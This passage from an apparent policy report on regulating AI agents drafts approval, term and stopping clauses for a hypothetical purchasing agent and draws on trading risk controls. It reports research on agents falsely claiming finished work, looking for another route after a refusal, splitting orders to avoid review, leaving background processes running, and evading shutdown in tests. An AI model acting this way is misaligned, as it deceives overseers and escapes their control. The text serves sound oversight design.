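Article 26 excludes financial services, so it wouldn't cover an agent that takes out a loan for its user. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) says that businesses selling only to other businesses fall outside the Act. The manufacturer isn't a consumer, so nobody would have to offer it the three settings. The proposal also leaves the validity of contracts to national law, so who pays when an agent misreads an instruction would depend on which of 27 legal systems applies.

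The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), this power would cover infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, with two-thirds of the EU's population. In coordinated cross-border cases, each country's maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Consumers and competitors could also bring claims.

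### What people do with approval requests

Much of the evidence on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until August 2026 asked users by default before it acted. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), McCain and colleagues analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. New users had every Claude Code action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience.

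Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (continuous stretches of work) compared with 5% for new users. McCain and colleagues infer that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with risk. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Programmers can also test code before they release it, but there is no quick test for whether a factory needs a pallet of bearings.

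The study also looked at 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents. People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude produced these estimates and sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so actual involvement was probably lower.

McCain and colleagues at Anthropic advise governments not to require approval of every action, because this would cause friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells the agent and gains when customers can leave it running, but its later experiment and research from outside the company give the advice some support.

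Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

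An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped only six commands that the check missed. Requiring commands to pass both the check and the testers' review would therefore have blocked 943.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with the automated check, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The result also covers commands whose wording shows that they are dangerous. A buyer may know that the factory will scrap a machine next month, but an automated check can't use that fact unless someone records it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

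Independent studies suggest why people approve so much. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do (some reports involved both). The study only covers cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often approval works.

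People may not notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) drew this conclusion from a preliminary study of 12 people, and also reports a later experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. If the conclusion is right, a buyer's sincere statement that they read every request is weak evidence that they did.

Supervision sometimes helps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight online tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, on websites with manipulative designs. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

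### Which actions should wait for a person?

Suppose the purchasing agent makes 4,000 tool calls a month, including 200 orders worth $50,000 in total. Five of those orders exceed $2,000 and together cost $15,000. With these invented figures, four approval rules would work as follows:

| A person approves | Requests a month | Value of orders the person sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 4,000 | $50,000 | The buyer stops reading |
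| Irreversible actions | Up to 200 | Up to $50,000 | Someone has to define "irreversible" |
| Orders above $2,000 | 5 | $15,000 | The agent can split orders |
| A weekly purchasing plan | 4 or 5 | Up to $50,000 | Urgent orders fall outside the plan |

A rule requiring the buyer to approve every action would produce about 190 requests each working day, most of them for harmless price checks and stock readings. If buyers behave like the testers, the rule would make them less likely to catch a bad order.

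Requiring approval for irreversible actions focuses human review on the mistakes that matter most. But whether an order can be reversed depends on the supplier's terms. One supplier may allow free cancellation for 48 hours, while another may charge 30% immediately. The law would therefore need a test such as "the deployer can cancel in full, without charge, for at least 48 hours". The manufacturer can also make orders easier to reverse by having the agent place them in a queue, where a buyer can delete them before they go out. Safin and Balta call a technique of this kind write staging. However, an order then goes ahead if the buyer forgets to check the queue.

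A value threshold is the easiest of these rules to check, but the agent could split a $6,000 order into four orders of $1,500. Adding up all orders to one supplier over 30 days would catch this, though not if the agent split the purchase among four suppliers. A fixed figure also goes out of date. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

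Some evidence supports weekly plans. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may often have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach rather than because they saw a danger, but they had evidently read it. A weekly plan would also let the buyer see that ten small orders add up to 60 days' supply.

The manufacturer could further reduce the number of approval requests by letting the agent act freely within a boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can do, cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. It warns that this works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. For the purchasing agent, the lists of parts and suppliers in the task-scope clause could serve as the boundary.

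### An approval clause for the purchasing agent

The following draft combines these rules and adds a test of the approver:

> 1. The deployer shall list in the mandate the kinds of action that the agent may take alone, may take only with approval, and may never take. Any kind of action not listed requires approval.
> 2. The following always require approval: (a) the first order of any part or from any supplier; (b) any commitment, unless the deployer has at least 48 hours to cancel it in full without charge; and (c) any order that brings the total placed with one supplier in 30 consecutive days above a limit recorded in the mandate.
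> 3. Only a named natural person with authority to make the commitment may approve it. They may approve a single order, or a written plan that lists each order for up to seven days.
> 4. A control that the agent cannot alter shall hold each order until it is approved. The control shall show the approver the supplier, quantity, price and cancellation terms, and how many days' supply the deployer would then have. It shall take these facts from the deployer's records, not from the agent's description.
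> 5. An approval covers only the order shown. If nobody replies, the control shall reject the order. If the agent proposes a refused order again, in whole or in part, the control shall require approval and show the earlier refusal.
> 6. Each year the deployer shall place among the real requests at least 20 test requests that the approver ought to refuse. An approver who refuses fewer than 16 may not approve orders until the deployer has changed the process and the approver has passed a new test.
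> 7. The deployer shall keep all requests, answers and test results for two years. The market surveillance authority may inspect them, run its own tests, order the deployer to suspend the agent, and fine a deployer that breaches paragraphs 1 to 6.

The default in paragraph 1 follows a design in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), where a person decides on anything that the rules neither forbid nor allow. If the platform gives the agent a new ability, such as selling surplus parts, the agent can't use it on its own until the manufacturer allows it to.

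Paragraph 4 prevents the agent from writing its own approval requests. Feng and colleagues ask how to stop a misaligned agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. An agent that wrote its own requests could describe an order for 5,000 unneeded bearings as "routine restocking". The control would instead show that the order raises the manufacturer's supply from 30 days to 200.

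Paragraph 5 is necessary because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* observes, agents are designed to look for another route when someone refuses a request. This helps when a supplier's website is down, but not when a buyer has just rejected a purchase. The control would need a rule for recognising the same purchase in another form, such as counting any order for the same part within 30 days as the same purchase.

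The test in paragraph 6 draws on Anthropic's experiment. A buyer who catches 90% of bad requests would pass about 96% of the time, and one who catches half would pass less than 1% of the time. Someone who performed like the paid testers would almost certainly fail. Buyers might learn to recognise the tests, and a manufacturer might make them too easy, so the authority needs power to run its own. The tests must also stay rare, because if half of all requests were bad, a buyer would check more carefully than the normal work requires and the score would be misleading.

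The clause would slow some of the manufacturer's orders. If a part fails on a Saturday night and its supplier doesn't allow free cancellation, the replacement order would have to wait for a buyer's approval. Rejecting the order when nobody replies could stop a production line. The manufacturer could name several approvers and put one on call, or agree on better cancellation terms with its suppliers in advance.

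The agent may also keep its orders below the level that requires human approval. If it buys familiar bearings from four familiar suppliers, on cancellable terms and below each supplier's threshold, it can raise stock from 30 days' supply to 60 without ever requesting approval.

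## How could time limits and stopping conditions be written into law?

A law could stop the purchasing agent from building up 60 days' supply through small orders by requiring the order system to refuse more of a part once 30 days' supply is in stock or on its way. It could also set a date on which the agent's authority ends. An inspector could easily check both rules. However, ending an agent's run doesn't end the orders, scheduled jobs and credentials it leaves behind. The manufacturer could also renew the agent's authority indefinitely, because parts always need restocking.

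### Three meanings of "time horizon"

People use "time horizon" to mean how long an agent runs, how far ahead it plans, or how long its task would take a skilled human. A law would have to specify which one it limits.

The law should limit how long an agent's authority lasts rather than how long each run lasts. Running time is the easiest to check because a platform's logs show when an agent starts and stops, but a limit on each run misses agents that work in short bursts. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist. A purchasing agent on that schedule would wake 4,320 times in 90 days, and a one-hour limit on each run might never affect it. To check a limit on authority, an inspector can compare the end date in the mandate with the date the agent's credentials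 expire.

How far ahead an agent plans is much harder to check. An agent can sign a three-year contract in a two-minute run. Nobody can reliably read its plans from the underlying model, and it may not follow a plan it writes down. A regulator can check how long the agent's commitments last, which the task-scope clause already limits, but this is only a proxy for how far ahead it plans. The agent might place a 60-day order to build goodwill with the supplier for 2029, and the order would look like any other.

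METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses "time horizon" as a measure of how difficult the tasks a model can do are. It mostly times skilled professionals on more than a hundred software tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously, and that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

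A regulator could commission this test, but the result would be too imprecise for a legal limit. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20, so nobody could say with confidence whether that model complied with an eight-hour limit. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

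The measure also works poorly for purchasing. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If a human buyer needs ten minutes to place an order, the agent's task counts as ten minutes long, even if it places orders for years.

### Six reasons to stop

A stopping condition is checkable if it depends on an event or a number in a record that the agent can't change. For the purchasing agent, the conditions could look like this:

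| Reason to stop | Checkable form | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Stock and open orders cover 30 days of use of a part | Orders for that part, until cover falls |
| Expiry | The 90-day term ends | All of the agent's work |
| Exhausted budget | Orders in the last 30 days total $50,000 | New orders, until older ones leave the 30-day window |
| Detected breach | The agent tries to change a limit or use another agent's credentials | All of the agent's work, until a person has investigated |
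| Repeated failure | A supplier rejects three orders in a row for the same part | Orders for that part, until a buyer takes over |
| Human order | A named person presses "stop" | All of the agent's work |

The completion criterion needs the most care. The control could calculate the number of days covered as

(stock on hand + quantity on order) ÷ average daily use.

Suppose the factory uses 30 bearings a day and has 600 on the shelf, which is 20 days' supply. The agent orders 300 more, which brings the total to 30 days' supply. The formula includes bearings on order because deliveries take time. If it counted only the shelf and delivery took ten days, the agent would calculate a new shortage every morning. It would order 330 the next day, then 360, and its orders would total 4,350 bearings before the first delivery arrived.

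Average daily use should come from the factory's records of the last few months, not from the agent's forecast. Otherwise, an agent biased toward holding more stock could double its target by predicting a busy winter.

"Supply is secure" would be a much worse stopping criterion. A maximising agent could always find another risk to reduce, such as a port closing or a supplier going bankrupt, so it would never finish. If a buyer and an inspector disagreed about whether the task was done, they would also have no record to check.

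An inspector should see an agent stop as well as read the condition meant to stop it, because a written condition doesn't prove that the agent will stop. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) lists 40 capabilities for assessors to rate in a released agent, including that "a run cannot continue without limit". Naik and colleagues applied their scheme to 30 public agent projects using only code and documentation. None could earn more than two of the seven stripes, because higher levels require evidence from actual runs. The levels are not yet validated, but the requirement for evidence from runs is sensible.

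### What the AI Act's stop button leaves out

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider can build this in or specify measures for the deployer to apply. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't define a safe state.

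If a system only scores job applications, it may be enough for it to stop producing scores, but an agent can leave much more behind. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, found that Claude and Gemini agents left background processes running, and that agents' long-lived processes had no single register and no common way to shut them down.

Shapira and colleagues show how easily such processes start. They asked an agent, Ash, to write the time in a file and watch for the file going out of date. Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported "Setup Complete!" In another test, they told Ash and a second agent to reply to each other's messages, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. The second agent also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

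The researchers were trying to cause loops, and Ash ended an earlier monitoring task by itself after about three minutes. But the nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, fewer than Ye and Tan's agents used without a contract on two average programming problems. A one-day time limit would have stopped the conversation, but a computing budget might not have.

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse its actions either. *Richard* (2026) describes a voice assistant in which ending the conversation doesn't cancel background tasks, and cancelling a task doesn't undo changes the task has already made in other systems. If the manufacturer stops its agent a minute after it orders $8,000 of bearings, the supplier will still send them.

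Credentials can also outlast a run, so a helper agent with its own supplier login may be able to keep buying after the main agent stops. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes revoking a mandate, which ends an agent's authority, from shutting the agent down, which ends its operation. The manufacturer can withdraw the agent's authority to buy, but if the agent runs on a platform's servers, the platform may be the only party able to shut it down.

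A court could interpret "a safe state" to cover helpers, scheduled jobs, open orders and credentials, but Article 14(4)(e) names none of them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is more specific. It has separate headings for normal, operational and emergency stops, for assemblies of machinery, and for failure of the power supply or communication network. A law on agents could make similar distinctions.

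### An orderly stop

To stop the purchasing agent safely, the manufacturer and its platform would have to act in this order:

1. The order system refuses new commitments from the agent and its helpers.
2. The manufacturer withdraws their credentials, including supplier logins and signed payment mandates.
3. The platform ends the agent, its helpers, and their background processes and scheduled jobs.
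4. A buyer checks each unfinished action with the supplier to find out whether it took effect.
5. The buyer decides which open orders to keep.
6. The manufacturer saves the logs and gives the buyer a list of expected deliveries and unfinished work.

Blocking new orders comes first because the other steps take time. The manufacturer withdraws the credentials before the platform ends the processes so that any scheduled job the platform overlooks can start but can't buy anything. The buyer needs a separate login because the agent's login no longer works.

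Suppose somebody stops the agent after it sends a $6,000 order but before the supplier replies. If a replacement agent assumes the order failed and sends it again, the manufacturer may have to pay for both. Cuneo and colleagues recommend checking whether retries avoid duplicate effects. The assistant in *Richard* keeps records of interrupted tasks and avoids automatically repeating changes to outside systems.

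A trading firm's kill function cancels unfilled orders immediately, but a manufacturer that cancelled every order for parts could halt its own production. A buyer should therefore review its open orders, starting with those due to ship soon.

An agent may also be halfway through a change when the stop arrives. For example, it might have cancelled an order with one supplier but not yet placed the replacement. A normal stop could give it ten minutes to finish, within its existing limits. An emergency stop would give it no time, so the buyer would have to place the replacement order.

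The list in step 6 should come from the manufacturer's records because an agent that is cut off may not leave a report. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents doing robotic manipulation tasks were supposed to finish by declaring success or failure. Of the 70 attempts without such a declaration, 69 had hit a budget limit. Some models have evaded shutdown instructions in tests, so an emergency stop shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

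There is little evidence on how well such a sequence would work. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each level of autonomy for agents that run computer networks come with execution budgets and duties to reverse failed changes. The survey found fairly strong evidence on agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less on agents that make changes.

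### Renewal, restarts and jobs that never end

To be useful, a term has to end unless a named person signs a new one. If the platform renews a 90-day term automatically, the agent will have a valid mandate whenever an inspector checks, but nobody at the manufacturer will have considered whether it is still needed.

The manufacturer could instead let the agent expire and start another with the same goal and saved memory. OpenClaw keeps an agent's long-term memory and operating instructions in files that the agent can edit. A new purchasing agent that loaded these files could continue a plan to make one supplier dependent on the manufacturer, even if its own mandate was only a day old. The law should therefore give any agent that takes over another's task, memory or credentials the same end date as the agent it replaces.

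A ban on saved memory would go too far, since the new agent benefits from knowing which suppliers deliver late. A buyer could let it keep order records and delivery times, but review any instructions the old agent wrote for itself. The buyer should also check important facts, because a false note that an order was cancelled could lead the new agent to buy the parts again.

*Agents in the Large* (2026) distinguishes one-off tasks, which finish when the user gets a particular result, from tasks that maintain conditions for a continuing service. Keeping a factory supplied, unlike restocking one part, has no natural end, and neither does monitoring machines for faults. A fixed end date could cause harm if it shut off the monitoring agent on a Sunday.

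Periodic reauthorisation suits these jobs best. If nobody renews its mandate, the purchasing agent could lose its power to place orders but still read stock records and warn a buyer about shortages. A monitoring agent could likewise keep sending alerts after it loses the power to shut down a machine.

Total review time depends on the number of agents. If a review takes two hours, one agent on 90-day terms needs about eight hours of review a year. A company with 500 such agents would need about 4,000 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Reviewers might then sign without reading, as people often do with approval requests. Longer terms for agents that can't spend money or change other people's systems would reduce this risk.

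An agent can also change long before its term ends. Cuneo and colleagues note that an earlier assessment applies only while its conditions still hold. If the platform replaces the underlying model on the second day, a review from the first day may be of little use. A law could require a new review when the model or the agent's tools change, but this would be expensive if the platform updates its models every few weeks.

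### When an agent reports that it has finished

One objection to completion criteria is that they encourage agents to declare success too early. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of documents or code in 1,140 runs across twelve models. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent.

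Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In the final reports for 622 of those runs, agents either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file. An AI model classified the reports. The tests covered only file reviews, so the figures may not apply to purchasing.

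Agents' reports on real work show a similar problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from developers' sessions with coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). In a separate set of cases where the agent admitted its error after a user objected, the most common problem was overstated success.

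Agents' admissions of failure may be more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents built or improved other agents, the record didn't support nine of the final reports, and all nine had claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that deployers should act immediately on an agent's report of failure and verify its report of success.

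The software around an agent can also record a task as complete when it isn't. *The Agent Board* (2026) reports 16 cases from one deployment, mostly document-formatting jobs, in which the system marked a delegated task as done when the agent stopped, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

The evidence is a good reason not to let an agent certify its own work, but it doesn't rule out completion criteria. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests a way to check the result by comparing the saved state of a shopping cart, order or travel booking with what the user asked for, without reading the model's reasoning. In one task, the agent had to cancel part of an order but keep the items that had already shipped.

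For the purchasing agent, the warehouse's stock records are an independent measure of this kind. The agent might overstate the stock to finish early or understate it to get more parts, but neither would work if warehouse staff counted the parts and the agent couldn't edit the count. A task such as "review all supplier contracts for risks" is harder to check, because logs can show which contracts the agent opened but not whether it understood them.

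### A term and stopping clause for the purchasing agent

> 1. The deployer shall record in the mandate an end date for the agent's authority, no more than 12 months after the authority begins. The authority shall not renew automatically.
> 2. For each part, the deployer shall record a completion criterion that states a quantity, a threshold and the record that supplies the figures. The agent shall not be able to alter that record, and the agent's own report shall not count as proof of completion.
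> 3. A control that the agent cannot alter shall reject any order that would take a part above its threshold, except to make up the smallest quantity the supplier sells. It shall reject every order after the end date.
> 4. The control shall suspend the agent if it tries to change a limit or use credentials not issued to it, or if a named person orders it to stop. After three consecutive failed orders for a part, the control shall pass that part to a named person.
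> 5. The deployer shall keep a register of every helper agent, background process, scheduled job and credential that operates under the mandate. The control shall reject orders from any not on the register.
> 6. Within five minutes of expiry or suspension, the deployer shall block new commitments under the mandate, withdraw all credentials on the register and end all processes on it. Within one working day, a named person shall review all open orders and unfinished actions, using the deployer's own records.
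> 7. Only a named natural person may renew the agent's authority, after reviewing its orders, stock levels, suspensions and saved instructions. The deployer shall repeat this review before the agent uses a different model or a new kind of tool. An agent that takes over another agent's task, memory or credentials shall keep the other agent's end date.
> 8. The deployer shall keep these records for two years. The market surveillance authority may inspect them, order a test stop without notice, order the deployer to suspend the agent, and fine a deployer that breaches paragraphs 1 to 7.

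The manufacturer would enter a 90-day term and a threshold of 30 days' supply. The 12-month maximum in paragraph 1 would prevent a company from choosing a distant expiry date, such as 2099. It is also easier for a legislator to set than a maximum budget, because a company of any size can review an agent once a year.

The exception in paragraph 3 is for parts that the factory rarely uses. If a machine needs one new belt a year, 30 days' supply is about a twelfth of a belt, and without the exception the agent could never buy one. The exception could also allow a large order if the supplier sells a part only by the pallet, so a buyer should record an acceptable pack size for each part.

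If the platform runs the agent, the manufacturer can't meet the five-minute deadline alone. It would need a contract requiring the platform to end the agent's processes on request. To test this, an inspector could demand a stop and then try to place a small order with the agent's old credentials. The inspector should also wait long enough for any overlooked scheduled job to run, since a one-hour test could easily miss a weekly job.

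Paragraph 3 restricts only what the agent can order, and the agent would still prefer more stock. While it waits for stock to fall, it could ask its approved suppliers every day to reserve their next batch of bearings for the manufacturer.

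## What do the risk controls on algorithmic trading show?

The clauses drafted so far rely on a control that rejects an agent's order before it reaches a supplier. Stockbrokers in the United States have had to run similar controls since 2011. These controls are the closest example of binding numerical limits on software that acts alone. They can stop very large mistakes, but firms have put them in the wrong place, set them too loosely or let staff click past the warnings. They are easier to run in trading than in most other work, because every order to an exchange goes through a member firm in a standard format that states what to buy or sell and how much.

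### The broker as gatekeeper

Investors who don't belong to a stock exchange trade on it through a member, usually a broker. By 2010 some brokers let customers' computers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks on the way. Traders called this "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for these orders, though it might not know about them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, banned the practice. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place $720 million of orders.

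Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker with access to an exchange has to:

- reject any order that would take a customer above a preset credit limit, or the broker itself above a preset capital limit;
- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat an earlier order;
- keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control";
- review the checks at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify each year that they comply with the rule.

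Exclusive control means a customer can't raise its own limit. A broker may let another broker run some checks on compliance with trading rules, but never the financial checks.

This arrangement is stronger than the budget clause, in which the manufacturer both sets the cap and runs the control. A broker may lose money if its customer can't pay, so it has its own reason to set a sensible limit. It also has a reason to skip the checks, because they take time and some customers want speed. But the rule binds every broker, so none can win customers by dropping the checks.

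The SEC also addressed customers who trade in several places at once. If a customer has a $1 million limit and uses five exchanges, the broker may allow $200,000 at each. It can't raise the limit at one exchange even if the customer has spent nothing at the others. A manufacturer that split its spending cap among four payment providers would face the same inconvenience.

### What the European regulation specifies

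The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists the checks that a firm must apply to orders before they reach a market:

- price collars, which block orders priced too far from a set reference;
- a maximum value for each order;
- a maximum volume, such as a number of shares;
- a maximum number of messages, so that an algorithm can't flood an exchange with new, changed and cancelled orders.

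A firm must also limit how many times a trading strategy can run in succession. Once the strategy reaches that limit, the system disables it until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and it must know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order.

Before an algorithm starts trading, the firm has to set limits on how many products it trades, how many markets it uses, the orders it places and the positions it holds. While the algorithm runs, someone independent of the trader also has to monitor it, with alerts that appear within five seconds.

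The regulation allows a firm to send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

### One order through the checks

Suppose a hedge fund's algorithm decides to buy 10,000 shares that currently trade at $20. The fund has a $1 million credit limit with its broker and has already placed $700,000 of orders. With invented thresholds, the broker's system would handle the order like this:

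1. It confirms that the fund may trade this share.
2. It compares the price with the market. The algorithm has offered $20.40, which is 2% above the market price, and the collar allows 5%.
3. It checks the size. The order is worth $204,000, below the maximum of $250,000, and the maximum volume is 15,000 shares.
4. It counts messages. The fund has sent 40 in the last second, and the limit is 100.
5. It adds the order to the fund's total, which rises to $904,000, and sends it to the exchange.

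If the algorithm malfunctions and sends the same order again, the total would reach $1,108,000, so the system rejects the second order. It does this even if the fund hasn't bought any shares yet, because the American rule counts orders when they go out. A broker may count an order at less than its full value if a sound model shows that many such orders never lead to a trade.

An excessive order has to be rejected before it reaches the exchange. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give its staff's views, rule out systems that send such an order and then try to cancel it quickly, because the exchange might fill it first. A kill function has the same limitation, since it can't recover the money once the trade has gone through.

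### Firms choose their own limits

Neither regulator sets the maximum order value or the credit limit. The SEC's staff leave the figure to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", but expect the broker to show why it chose that figure and how the figure meaningfully limits the possible loss. The broker may raise a limit after the limit blocks an order, if it records the reasons. Trading law therefore already combines a number that a computer applies with a looser duty to choose the number sensibly, as suggested earlier for the purchasing agent's spending cap.

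The looser duty is harder to enforce because a supervisor can see at once that a firm has no limit, but needs to know the firm's business to judge that a $2 billion limit is too high. Two well-documented failures show how regulators have judged firms' limits after an accident.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. This account follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

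Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that ran SMARS. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

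When trading opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg on that server. Without the counter, it kept sending orders, and in 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

Power Peg no longer had a check for whether an order was complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. A purchasing agent could fail the same way if the stock system recorded that 300 bearings were on order but the agent's control never received that information.

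Knight had several chances to stop the losses:

- From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order.
- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
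- A price control ignored these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.
- Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those too.

Knight's checks on orders entering SMARS worked as designed, and the 212 orders were genuine. But SMARS then created the bad orders, and Knight had no adequate check between SMARS and the exchanges.

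The rule had been in force for a year, and Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that it complied. Its chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March. Because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, but he and the eight senior employees who signed supporting statements believed the controls met the rule. A certificate based on a firm's review of its own controls shows little more than what its signatories believe.

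Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost it, so the fine can't have added much to Knight's incentive to avoid another. The harm to others is a stronger reason for public enforcement. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%, and some other traders got worse prices as a result.

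### Citigroup, May 2022

A hard limit blocks an action, whereas a soft limit only triggers a warning that the recipient can override. Citigroup's London trading arm had both kinds of limit in place on 2 May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes, almost minute by minute, how one mistaken order went through them.

A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, which created a $444 billion order for 349 stocks. A data feed had failed, so the system used −1 as the price of a unit and displayed a value of −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

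According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large British banks and investment firms, a window with 711 warnings opened at 8:56 a.m. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 reported hard limits and the rest soft ones. The trader overrode all the soft limits with one click. A final box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

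| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard limits blocked part of it | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading algorithm rejected part because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended part after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| No control suspended the rest | 42 | $24.6bn |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, which limited the damage. By the time the trader noticed and cancelled the order at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. One European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

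The hard limits blocked over half of the order, while the soft limits, which only gave warnings, stopped none of it. The final warning box contained one correct figure, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and still did not stop the order. Warnings are a weak check when they go to the person who has just made the mistake and still believes the order is right.

Staff who were supposed to monitor trading did no better. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had fixed it.

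The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Authority, describes the case as the Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### How supervisors treated the lax limits

The FCA found that Citigroup's hard limit of $2 billion for each stock was too high to be effective. It also objected to a control that suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

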